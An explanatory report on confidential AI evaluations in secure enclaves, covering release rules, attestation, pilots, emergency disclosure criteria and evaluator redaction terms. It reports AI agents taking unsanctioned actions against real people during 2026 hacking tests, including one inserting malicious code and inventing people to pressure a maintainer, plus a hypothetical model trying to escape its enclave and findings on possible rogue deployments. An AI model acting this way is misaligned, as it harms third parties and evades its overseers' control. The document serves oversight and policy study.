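# Emergency disclosure and amendment of pre-agreed release rules in confidential AI evaluations

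## How a confidential AI evaluation fixes in advance what it will reveal

A confidential AI evaluation is a test of an AI model in which the *model owner* and the *evaluator* keep their materials secret from each other. The evaluator supplies the test and receives the result. Either party may be a company or a state. Both load their materials into a sealed computing environment, where the test runs, and only a result in a form they agreed on beforehand leaves. The *release policy* is their set of rules on what may leave the environment, to whom and when.

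Parties who distrust each other can accept such a test because each can work out beforehand the most it could reveal. But the test may uncover a danger that the agreed result cannot express, after both sides have promised to release nothing else. Research on confidential evaluation has focused mostly on keeping the secrets safe. It has hardly addressed whether anyone may release more in that case, and on what conditions, or how the parties can later change the rules or let them lapse without destroying the trust the rules were meant to create.

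### What each side wants to hide

The most valuable part of a modern AI model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, the model. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. They say owners also guard the model's internal design, its training methods and data, and details of how its safeguards work, which an attacker could use to bypass them.

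The evaluator needs to keep the test secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has seen the questions in training to a student who has seen the exam paper in advance, and whose perfect score is meaningless. Questions can leak into training by accident, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that this happened with roughly half of 31 models. An owner who knows the questions could also deliberately train the model to underperform on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this risk as a main reason for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues point to Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and changed how their emission controls worked.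 Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous to publish.

Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P_M be what the model owner wants to keep private and R_M what the owner requires, and let P_E and R_E be the same for the evaluator. The problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. The second overlap is easy to miss because an owner seldom needs the evaluator's questions themselves. But the owner does want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the evaluation, which exposes the questions.

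The two usual arrangements each put one side's secrets at risk. If the evaluator sends its questions to the model owner's servers, it has to trust the owner's word that nobody keeps a copy. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark were unwilling to do that, so they tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions. If the owner instead hands over the model's weights, it risks losing the model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading company's weights to protect a benchmark.

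### Enclaves and attestation

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a new key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A cloud company that removed the memory chips from its own server would find only scrambled data on them.

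That does not protect the secrets if the program inside copies them out, so each party also has to know which program is running. Each party can learn this through *attestation*, a hardware-signed statement of exactly which software an enclave is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer (a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one character of the software differs) before passing control to it. The chip signs the full list of hashes. Before relying on the enclave, a party checks the signature, makes sure the statement is fresh by having it include a random number the party chose, and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It can compute the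 expected hashes itself if the source code is public and always builds into an identical file.

According to Trask and colleagues, the arrangement still requires some trust, because the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer could defeat it by colluding. The attestation also covers only what went into the fingerprint. The security firm Trail of Bits (2026), in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, found 28 issues in one such system, eight of them of high severity. In one, the system loaded configuration files after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made it run hostile code while the attestation still looked correct. Similarly, if the release rules are in a settings file outside the fingerprint, a valid attestation is no evidence of which rules are in force.

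### One run from start to finish

Trask and colleagues describe a full procedure based on PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined. First, the owner submits the program that runs the model, and the evaluator submits the program that asks the questions and processes the answers. Each reviews the other's program, and the enclave runs only code that both have approved. An evaluator can write code for a model it has never seen by using a mock, an invented stand-in with the same interface. If a program contains trade secrets, its author can black out parts of it. A software tool then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

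One of the parties hosts the enclave by launching it and paying for it. The host's only special power is to switch the enclave off, so it can prevent a result but cannot read or alter one.

Each party now requests the enclave's attestation and checks it. If the fingerprints match, and only then, one party loads the model's weights and the other loads the questions, each through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The code then puts the questions to the model, collects the responses and turns them into the agreed result. The enclave sends that result to the recipients the parties named when they submitted the code, either one party or both, and shuts down. Everything else from the run is lost at shutdown, unless the parties have arranged to keep evidence under seal.

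The *output schema* is the part of the release policy that fixes the form and possible values of the result. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), for example, the enclave outputs a single aggregated result. The hardware signs a statement binding that result to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the audit data, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log. Anyone can later confirm that the model got that score on that test without seeing the weights or the questions. The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues attribute much of the overhead to the processors and expect suitable graphics chips to remove most of it.

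Evaluators who want to examine a model's internal computations need more detailed output than a single score. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a "governed egress pipeline" that limits how much these evaluators can extract. The pipeline has not yet been built or tested.

Code can enforce the schema and the list of recipients in a release policy, but any limits the policy sets on what recipients do with the result afterwards are ordinary promises that code cannot enforce.

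### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

In 2024 staff of the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and of the AI company Anthropic tried the procedure with OpenMined. Neither side put a real secret at risk, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, stood in for the institute's questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the researcher submitted the evaluation code with explicit input, output and runtime policies, staff on both sides reviewed and signed the submission, and the results went only to the researcher who had started the run. The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the files, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time reaching agreement, with everyone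 already on the same call. The pilot left one gap in secrecy, which was that the researcher could see the model's full architecture.

Two years later, in August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests involving real secrets. Two outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. The AVERI test ran in an enclave on Google's cloud with a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of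 a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

The AVERI test released much more to the evaluators than Attestable Audits did. The diagram in *Double Blind Evals* shows aggregate metrics leaving the enclave, but in the description of the AVERI test, the institute's staff decrypt the model's outputs and judge them. People therefore see a finding in such a test whatever the final score is, which is not the case when the enclave grades the test by itself.

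Trask and colleagues admit several weaknesses. Running the model purely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection and outside the approved list of functions, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. This last weakness matters more than its brief mention suggests, because the general argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider would need a manufacturer's help to cheat a customer. Here the cloud provider belonged to the same company as the model owner, from whom AVERI was hiding its questions, and that company also helped verify the enclave. This was tolerable for a cooperative pilot, but rivals would be unlikely to accept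 it.

For releasing results, the paper describes mutual approval of code and the choice of recipients, but no procedure for an emergency release or for amending the terms. Without such a procedure, either party can block any further output, because it would need new code that both must approve. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 working draft on verification between hostile states, comes somewhat closer to providing one. It recommends that the parties agree on a procedure for "escalating levels of disclosure and investigation", but the procedure is meant for a failed technical check, which might be a malfunction or cheating, and the draft does not cover what an investigation would involve. Future standards may address these gaps, since the US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

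### State A and State B

In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, each fear what the other's most capable AI model could do, and they agree that State B will test State A's model. Real rivals have taken small steps in this direction. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. In September of that year, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (Fortune, 2026, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

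Between states, the hardware is itself a problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed that countries evaluate each other's models in enclaves running only code that both had approved, but doubted that the chips of the time would withstand a well-resourced government. According to the 2026 working draft, rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors at all. It proposes that each side run the computation on its own machines and that they compare the outputs before any disclosure. Even if A and B agreed on such an arrangement and the hardware were perfect, they would still face the problem of the alarming finding.

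State A owns the model and State B evaluates it. The test covers biological capability (how far the model could help someone make a biological weapon) and cyber capability (how far it could help someone break into computer systems). Inside the enclave, grading code that both states have approved turns the model's responses into a label of low, moderate or high for each domain. Both governments receive the two labels, but no scores, transcripts or comments leave the enclave.

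Two domains with three labels each allow nine possible results, so a run can convey at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of information. State A wants the limit this low because State B writes the test, and a paragraph of free text could carry some of A's secrets in its choice of words. The bits add up over repeated runs (twenty could convey about 63), so State A has a reason to cap the number of runs. According to the working draft, deliberately triggered faults, such as crashes, can also leak one bit each, so the parties should agree beforehand on a tolerable rate of faults.

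Suppose that during the biological test the model writes a complete and apparently workable plan for a weapon against which no country has a defence. The enclave releases "high", the same label it would release for a model that exceeded the threshold by a single question, so neither government can tell which has happened. Or suppose that the model does poorly in both domains but spends part of the run trying to break out of the enclave. The schema has no label for an escape attempt, so both governments receive "low" for each domain.

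## What counts as an emergency disclosure

An *emergency disclosure* is made in response to an alarming finding and gives out more information, or reaches more recipients, than the ordinary output rules allow. American law on private messages has a similar exception. A company that stores people's messages may pass them to a government body if it believes in good faith that an "emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" leaves no time for delay (U.S. Code, 2010).

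Other kinds of release can look like emergency disclosure from outside. Suppose State B's government learns that State A's model wrote a complete plan for a biological weapon during the test. If the output schema had a label for complete plans and the enclave released it, State B received an ordinary permitted result. If a bug let part of the transcript out, that was an accidental leak, because nobody decided to release anything. If a court ordered one of the evaluator's staff to hand over notes, the law compelled the disclosure, whether or not the notes contained anything alarming. Some laws require people to report dangers, so a disclosure can be both compelled and an emergency one. An *amendment* is a change to the release policy made with the consent its own rules require. For example, the two states could add a label for complete plans to all later runs without releasing anything about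 this one.

An *override* is a disclosure that the release policy does not permit, made on moral or legal grounds. An emergency disclosure is therefore an override only if the policy does not permit it. The policy may contain an *emergency clause*, a provision agreed before the run that states when and how an emergency disclosure may be made. If State B's officials follow that clause, their disclosure is not an override. If the policy has no such clause and they warn the world anyway, their warning is both an emergency disclosure and an override. An override can also occur without an emergency, for example when an official breaks the policy to expose bribery.

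### Who knows about the danger

Whether anyone can make an emergency disclosure depends on who knows about the danger. This could be nobody, the evaluator's staff, an evaluator that has inferred the danger from the label, or only the model owner.

In the State A test as agreed, nobody would learn of a grave danger in the model's answers, because code grades them and the transcript disappears when the enclave shuts down. A treaty obliging each government to report any such danger to the other would make no difference, because no official would have anything to report. Officials also couldn't recover the detail later. They could repeat the test with a more detailed output schema only if State A consented, and the model might not give the same answer again. After two "low" labels, neither government would have a reason to ask. A duty to disclose therefore has no effect in this case unless the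 code can recognise the danger during the run, and then either report it through an output value or store the evidence under seal for someone to open later.

Disclosure doesn't require a change to the code when people read the answers, as AVERI's staff did in the 2026 pilot. If the model had written a weapon plan, they could have told others. Someone in that position may have a duty to warn, but may also be bound by a promise of confidentiality. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, which would let them learn far more than a transcript shows. It recommends that the agreement preserve any legal right to blow the whistle and specify what happens if a court demands the findings. If evaluators disclose what they have read, recipients have only their word for it unless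 the enclave signed the transcript.

Even without reading a transcript, an evaluator may learn more from a label than the other side does, because it knows its own questions. *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands's survey of how programs deliberately release secrets, describes a way to model an observer's knowledge by the secrets the observer still cannot tell apart. Here, someone who sees only the label cannot distinguish two transcripts that the grading code labels the same. Suppose the biological test has 20 questions, a model needs 19 correct answers for a "high", and five questions concern the production step that State B's scientists consider the main obstacle to a weapon. A model labelled "high" must have answered at least four of those five correctly. State B can infer this from the label, but State A cannot, because it never saw the questions. The cap of about 3.2 bits per run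 limits how finely labels can distinguish transcripts, but a single bit can still reveal what State B most wants to know.

Whether State B may share that conclusion depends on the policy's wording. If the policy restricts only "the result", the parties could argue over whether it covers a conclusion that State B drew from the label and its own questions. Sharing the conclusion would also put State B at a disadvantage, because explaining how it knew would require revealing what the questions were about.

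Finally, the model owner may be the only one who knows. State A can run its model on its own machines at any time, and a "high" label gives it good reason to investigate. It can reveal facts about its own model without permission, as long as it keeps State B's questions secret, but it may not want to. Charnock and colleagues see the same weakness in assessments that begin only after a worrying event at a company. Many such events are visible only from inside the company, so evaluators depend on it to report them accurately and on time.

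### How much to release, and to whom

The smallest emergency disclosure reveals only that there is an alarm. A larger one also gives the domain, such as biology. Still larger disclosures include evidence, such as a score or a description of what the model did, and the largest include the dangerous details themselves, in this case the weapon plan. The loss of secrecy rises steeply along this scale. In the State A test, an alarm that is either on or off doubles the nine possible results to 18, which adds one bit. An alarm with four values (none, biological, cyber, other) adds two bits. A page of written evidence, at 3,000 characters of eight bits each, can hold up to 24,000 bits.

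The other scale is who receives the disclosure: the model owner, a neutral body, governments or the public. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an intermediary of this kind, but only for the United States. Its "coordinator" would receive evidence of capabilities with both harmful and beneficial uses, and pass noteworthy reports to those who could analyse them and respond. Two rival states would need a coordinator that both trusted.

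The two scales are independent. State B could tell the whole world only that there had been an alarm, or it could send the complete plan to State A alone. Charnock and colleagues treat the two as separate decisions. They list four levels of public reporting, from no information to a detailed report, and four arrangements for escalating a concern, the furthest of which reaches a government body. An evaluator could publish a redacted report and send a government a nearly unredacted one.

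The AAIMES Network, a group of public institutes that work on AI measurement, recommends different levels of detail for different audiences. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that developers receive detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, that trusted bodies such as governments receive sensitive material under controls, and that the public receive nothing that would help someone misuse the model. This advice is sensible, and it is needed because the audience alone does not determine the level of detail.

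A rule about one scale therefore cannot replace a rule about the other. Sabelfeld and Sands make a similar distinction in computer security, classifying releases by what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. A shop's policy might allow its system to reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase, without specifying who chooses the digits. An attacker could then ask for different digits each time and collect the whole number. Similarly, if the release policy allowed State B to disclose "an alarm in the biological test" but named no recipient, State B could announce the alarm on television. If the policy named a recipient but didn't limit the content, State B could send that recipient the plan.

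### When a finding is alarming

Evaluators have no settled test for what counts as an emergency disclosure. Charnock and colleagues suggest reserving reports to government for cases such as possible crimes or imminent threats to safety, but leave open which criteria should trigger escalation in general. Criteria for breaking confidentiality to protect people are more developed. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) asked when an AI company may report a user's conversation to the police without a request. They compared the American exception for stored messages with the health privacy law HIPAA and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require a serious harm and a judgment made in good faith or based on the facts, and Cheon and colleagues made both of these strict requirements.

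They concern a person who may intend violence, and a model's test result is only partly similar. With that reservation, an alarming finding can be defined as evidence from the test that there is a real likelihood of a model causing or enabling death or serious injury before the ordinary rules can deal with the danger, where a fuller or wider disclosure could reduce the harm.

Cheon and colleagues' severity threshold excludes risks to property or rights alone. Perset and Aranda (2024) use a broader one in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD. Their definition of a "serious AI hazard" includes serious harm to property and serious breaches of intellectual property law. The narrower threshold suits rivals better. Almost any capable model could do serious damage to property, so under the broader one State B could find an emergency whenever it wanted to see more of State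 A's secrets. The definition still has to include attacks on hospitals or power grids, because they can kill people.

Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of probability and severity. The simplest such function multiplies the two, but then a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths has the same expected toll as 1,000 certain deaths, so a large enough imagined catastrophe would count as an emergency on almost no evidence. The parties therefore also need a minimum standard of evidence, for instance that specialists judged the plan workable or that it passed the agreed grading code. They should also consider how much the model adds, since a plan that anyone could find in a library hardly makes an attack more likely.

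Imminence is harder to apply, because a capability doesn't show when harm would occur. Cheon and colleagues allow narrow exceptions to this condition if the company has published them in advance. Without exceptions, they argue, a company could not report someone who was clearly obtaining weapons but had not named a day. For a model, the parties can compare how soon someone could use the capability with how long the ordinary remedy would take, whether that is the next scheduled test or negotiating an amendment. A dangerous model already open to the public would meet the condition, but one locked in a government laboratory might not, unless it was likely to be stolen.

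The last condition is that the disclosure would let some recipient do something useful that the ordinary result would not. Cheon and colleagues only recommend choosing a recipient suited to the risk. There is a case for making this condition a requirement in a confidential evaluation, since every extra release reveals some of what the owner wants kept secret and a warning can spread harmful knowledge. The condition also helps determine how much to release. Cheon and colleagues require a company to hand over only what is necessary to prevent the harm, which will often be the alarm and its domain.

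### Three findings from the State A test

The complete weapon plan behind a plain "high" label easily meets the severity condition. It meets the likelihood condition if the plan works, and the imminence condition if people outside the laboratory can use the model. It is less clear that disclosure could help. State A already knows that its model scored "high", and if it locks away every model with that label, more detail would not change what it does. More detail would matter if State A had released its last five models even though they all scored "high". It would also matter to scientists who could start work on a vaccine. They would need to know the type of pathogen, which they could not learn from an alarm alone, but they would need much less than the full plan.

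Suppose instead that the model answers a question about toxins in the biological test with a workable route to a nerve agent, a chemical weapon. The schema has no chemical domain, and both governments receive "low" twice. Disclosure could help more here than in the case of the "high" label, because the results falsely reassure both governments. The danger is also harder to detect, because grading code written for biology may not recognise a chemical weapon. If it doesn't, even an alarm built into the schema would not be triggered. A specialist reading the answers would probably notice. Without human readers, the parties would need a program inside the enclave that checked for dangers of any kind, and they would have to accept some false alarms.

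A model can also act harmfully during the test. Perset and Aranda call an event that leads to harm an "incident" and one that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard", which includes near misses. If State A's model tries to break out of the enclave and the enclave contains it, that is a near miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious case in July 2026, during a hacking test in which it deliberately gave AI agents access to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

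In such a case the harm is clearly imminent, because the attack is already under way. Before publishing its account, AISI notified GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and to alert the users the agent had contacted. A list of permitted recipients that included only the model owner, a neutral body and governments would have left out both GitHub and the people under attack. The people under attack have made no promise of secrecy, so they can report what they see.

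AISI's security team discovered the attack from unusual network traffic and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. The host of an enclave could similarly stop the model by switching the enclave off, without disclosing anything. But that would also destroy any transcript not already sealed, and with it the best evidence of what the model had been doing.

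## What evaluators of AI models have been allowed to disclose

Outside evaluators have tested AI companies' models under confidentiality agreements for several years, and some of the terms are public. These terms are the closest practical guide to what an evaluator could say about an alarming finding, but only by analogy, because none of the evaluations were enclave tests between rivals. The evaluators were a nonprofit, a government institute and commercial testing firms. Their staff could read the models' answers and could have disclosed the findings by breaking the agreements, which were all that kept the findings secret.

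### Non-disclosure agreements

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, did early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said this work should not be described as an audit, partly because it was all done under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to inform decisions about releasing the models.

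METR published an account of the tests in March 2023, but it could publish findings only if the companies agreed. When an evaluator has a duty to report dangers, its silence is some evidence that it found none. METR had no such duty, so outsiders could have inferred nothing if it had stayed silent.

By 2025 OpenAI had a standard process for letting evaluators publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. They may use their results in non-commercial research if they reveal no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission and get its written approval of the text before any publication or disclosure. OpenAI says it reviews the text for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results.

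The broad definition of confidential information covers everything a non-public model produces, anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using such a model, and the terms of the contract. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released that version by the evaluator's proposed publication date. If an unreleased model wrote a plan for a biological weapon, the plan would be confidential both as the model's output and as the evaluator's discovery.

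In another excerpt, which seems to come from a different agreement because it names the parties differently, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Researchers may publish non-commercial work on a version that is available to everyone, but not results from versions that OpenAI never released. An evaluator could therefore repeat a test on the public model and report any danger it found, but only after everyone had access to that model. The recipient of confidential information may also disclose it when a law or court order requires, if the recipient tries to limit the disclosure and lets the other party take part in the proceedings.

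None of these excerpts lets an evaluator warn a government or the public on its own judgement. A full contract might contain such an exception, but OpenAI has not published a full contract. OpenAI's later advice to evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), lists what a good report should contain, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but has no procedure for urgent findings.

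Evaluators also restrict their own staff. Under the rules METR described in February 2026, only the researchers working on a non-public model may see its answers, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They also learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because a few such denials could let a listener work out what it does have. Only a handful of people at METR might know about an alarming finding.

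### What METR removed from its GPT-5 report

METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed it. When readers asked about redactions, Lucas Sato of METR listed three: details and wording from a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

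Readers still have to trust METR that the missing material was unimportant, but the list narrows down what could be missing without revealing the material itself. METR's later reports open with a formal statement of this kind.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had more freedom in a pilot it ran in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR published an industry-wide report in May.

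No company had the right to approve that final report, although earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR notified the four companies by sending them a draft a week before the planned publication date, and made only minor edits and additions in response to their comments.

The companies could still remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR stated at the top of the report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted, and acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without comment.

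METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced which redactions it contested. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. It still depends on the companies because it cannot test an unreleased model unless the owner grants access.

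The pilot had a larger gap, because any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the first piece of non-public information for the report. METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could have read about a grave danger in its own report and then withdrawn. Readers of the public report would not have known that it had taken part.

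This makes the published results hard to interpret. Suppose five companies join, METR finds a grave danger at one of them, and that company leaves. The public report then covers only the four companies where METR found none, and every sentence in it is true. Nothing suggests that any company did this in 2026, but a reader could not tell if one had. By contrast, the other party would at least notice if an enclave's host switched the machine off to suppress a result.

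METR offered the silent exit to help build working relationships with the companies. Without it, the four competitors might not have taken part in a process that had no established template. The pilot produced information that the public would not otherwise have had. METR wrote that the design was not meant to provide "robust accountability" and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

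METR's summary of the terms describes no exception for grave findings. METR did reach the worrying conclusion that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), though it thought the agents could not have made them highly robust. METR could publish this conclusion without anyone's approval because it was a general judgement about the industry. A specific finding about one company's unreleased model would have depended on non-public facts, which that company could have withheld.

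### When the withheld evidence changed the verdict

METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. Anthropic can leave material out of the public version of its report and may also have the right to redact parts of METR's review. METR received an unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for a review published in March 2026.

Anthropic's February report on automated research relied on internal tests, monitoring and a survey of how staff used its models, but gave only summaries of the results. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed their conclusions, but they did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

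Withheld evidence had a clearer effect in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report to assess Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they said so in the published review.

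Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text. Readers therefore saw METR's full conclusions, but not all the evidence behind them. They were told that the missing examples mattered and in which direction, but not what the examples were.

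That is a very small disclosure. An evaluator who may say only that the withheld evidence makes the picture worse, better or no different can choose among three messages, which convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. Such a message reveals little of the model owner's confidential information, yet it warns readers not to rely on the public evidence alone. Readers can depend on it only if the evaluator can send it without the owner's consent. Under the October terms, Anthropic could have deleted the sentence or stopped the whole review.

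### What changed in the autumn of 2026

Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future, because Anthropic had just announced a new arrangement. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto their conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that it could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both accounts are consistent with what METR published three weeks later.

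METR lists its second risk assessment exercise as running from August to October 2026. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

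METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

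These terms improve on the spring pilot in two ways. METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, and Anthropic had announced the work publicly, so it could hardly have withdrawn unnoticed. METR could also disagree with the company publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

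However, when a conclusion is published without most of its evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so an outsider cannot assume that a competent evaluator would reach the right answer. The November assessment supports this concern, since METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

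Anthropic's reason for secrecy is also serious, because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. The usefulness of a conclusion without the evidence behind it depends on who receives it. A government that trusts METR could act on "the risk is now high" alone, but a rival that suspected METR of bias would have little reason to.

### Disclosing the incidents of summer 2026

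In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or systems during hacking tests. Unlike the risk reports, these cases show how quickly evaluators and companies pass on bad news. One case was the attack that AISI detected in its own tests, and others involved Irregular, a security company that runs tests for several AI developers. The dates below come from AISI, OpenAI (2026), Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and an article in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

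| Case | Who found it, and when | Who received notice | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of Anthropic and OpenAI models | AISI, 28 July | GitHub, before publication; OpenAI, 3 August | AISI and OpenAI, 4 August |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | Irregular, by 29 July | OpenAI, 29 July; affected third parties, no date given | OpenAI, 4 August |
| Three incidents with Anthropic models | Anthropic, by 30 July | Two affected organisations; Anthropic was still trying to reach a third | Anthropic, 30 July |
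| A fourth Anthropic incident, from January | Anthropic, August | All affected parties, by 9 September | Anthropic, 9 September |

AISI published its own findings a week after discovering the attack. Irregular informed its client, OpenAI, which told the public six days later. Irregular later answered press questions and planned a white paper on running such tests safely. This difference is to be expected between a government institute, whose job includes warning the public, and a commercial firm that needs to keep its clients. But Irregular was no slower to tell OpenAI, which heard from Irregular on 29 July and from AISI on 3 August, six days after AISI had found the problem.

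The longest delay in disclosure involved an incident in January that nobody knew about for months. Anthropic found the first three incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, a method it chose partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the January incident, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The people affected in January had to wait months for an explanation, and no contract term could have shortened that wait, because the evidence was in a log that nobody had read. After the summer's disclosures, METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported at the end of August that it had no evidence of similar behaviour.

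Victims could not be relied on to raise the alarm. According to ComplexDiscovery, neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first contacted had noticed anything. But Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had detected a break-in by OpenAI's models and begun to contain it before OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. METR later published a brief independent investigation of that incident.

AISI and Anthropic also released their information in stages, which shows that a first warning does not have to wait for an explanation of the event. AISI's first account came out within a week, along with a plan for METR to conduct an independent review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, more than eleven weeks later, together with an independent report.

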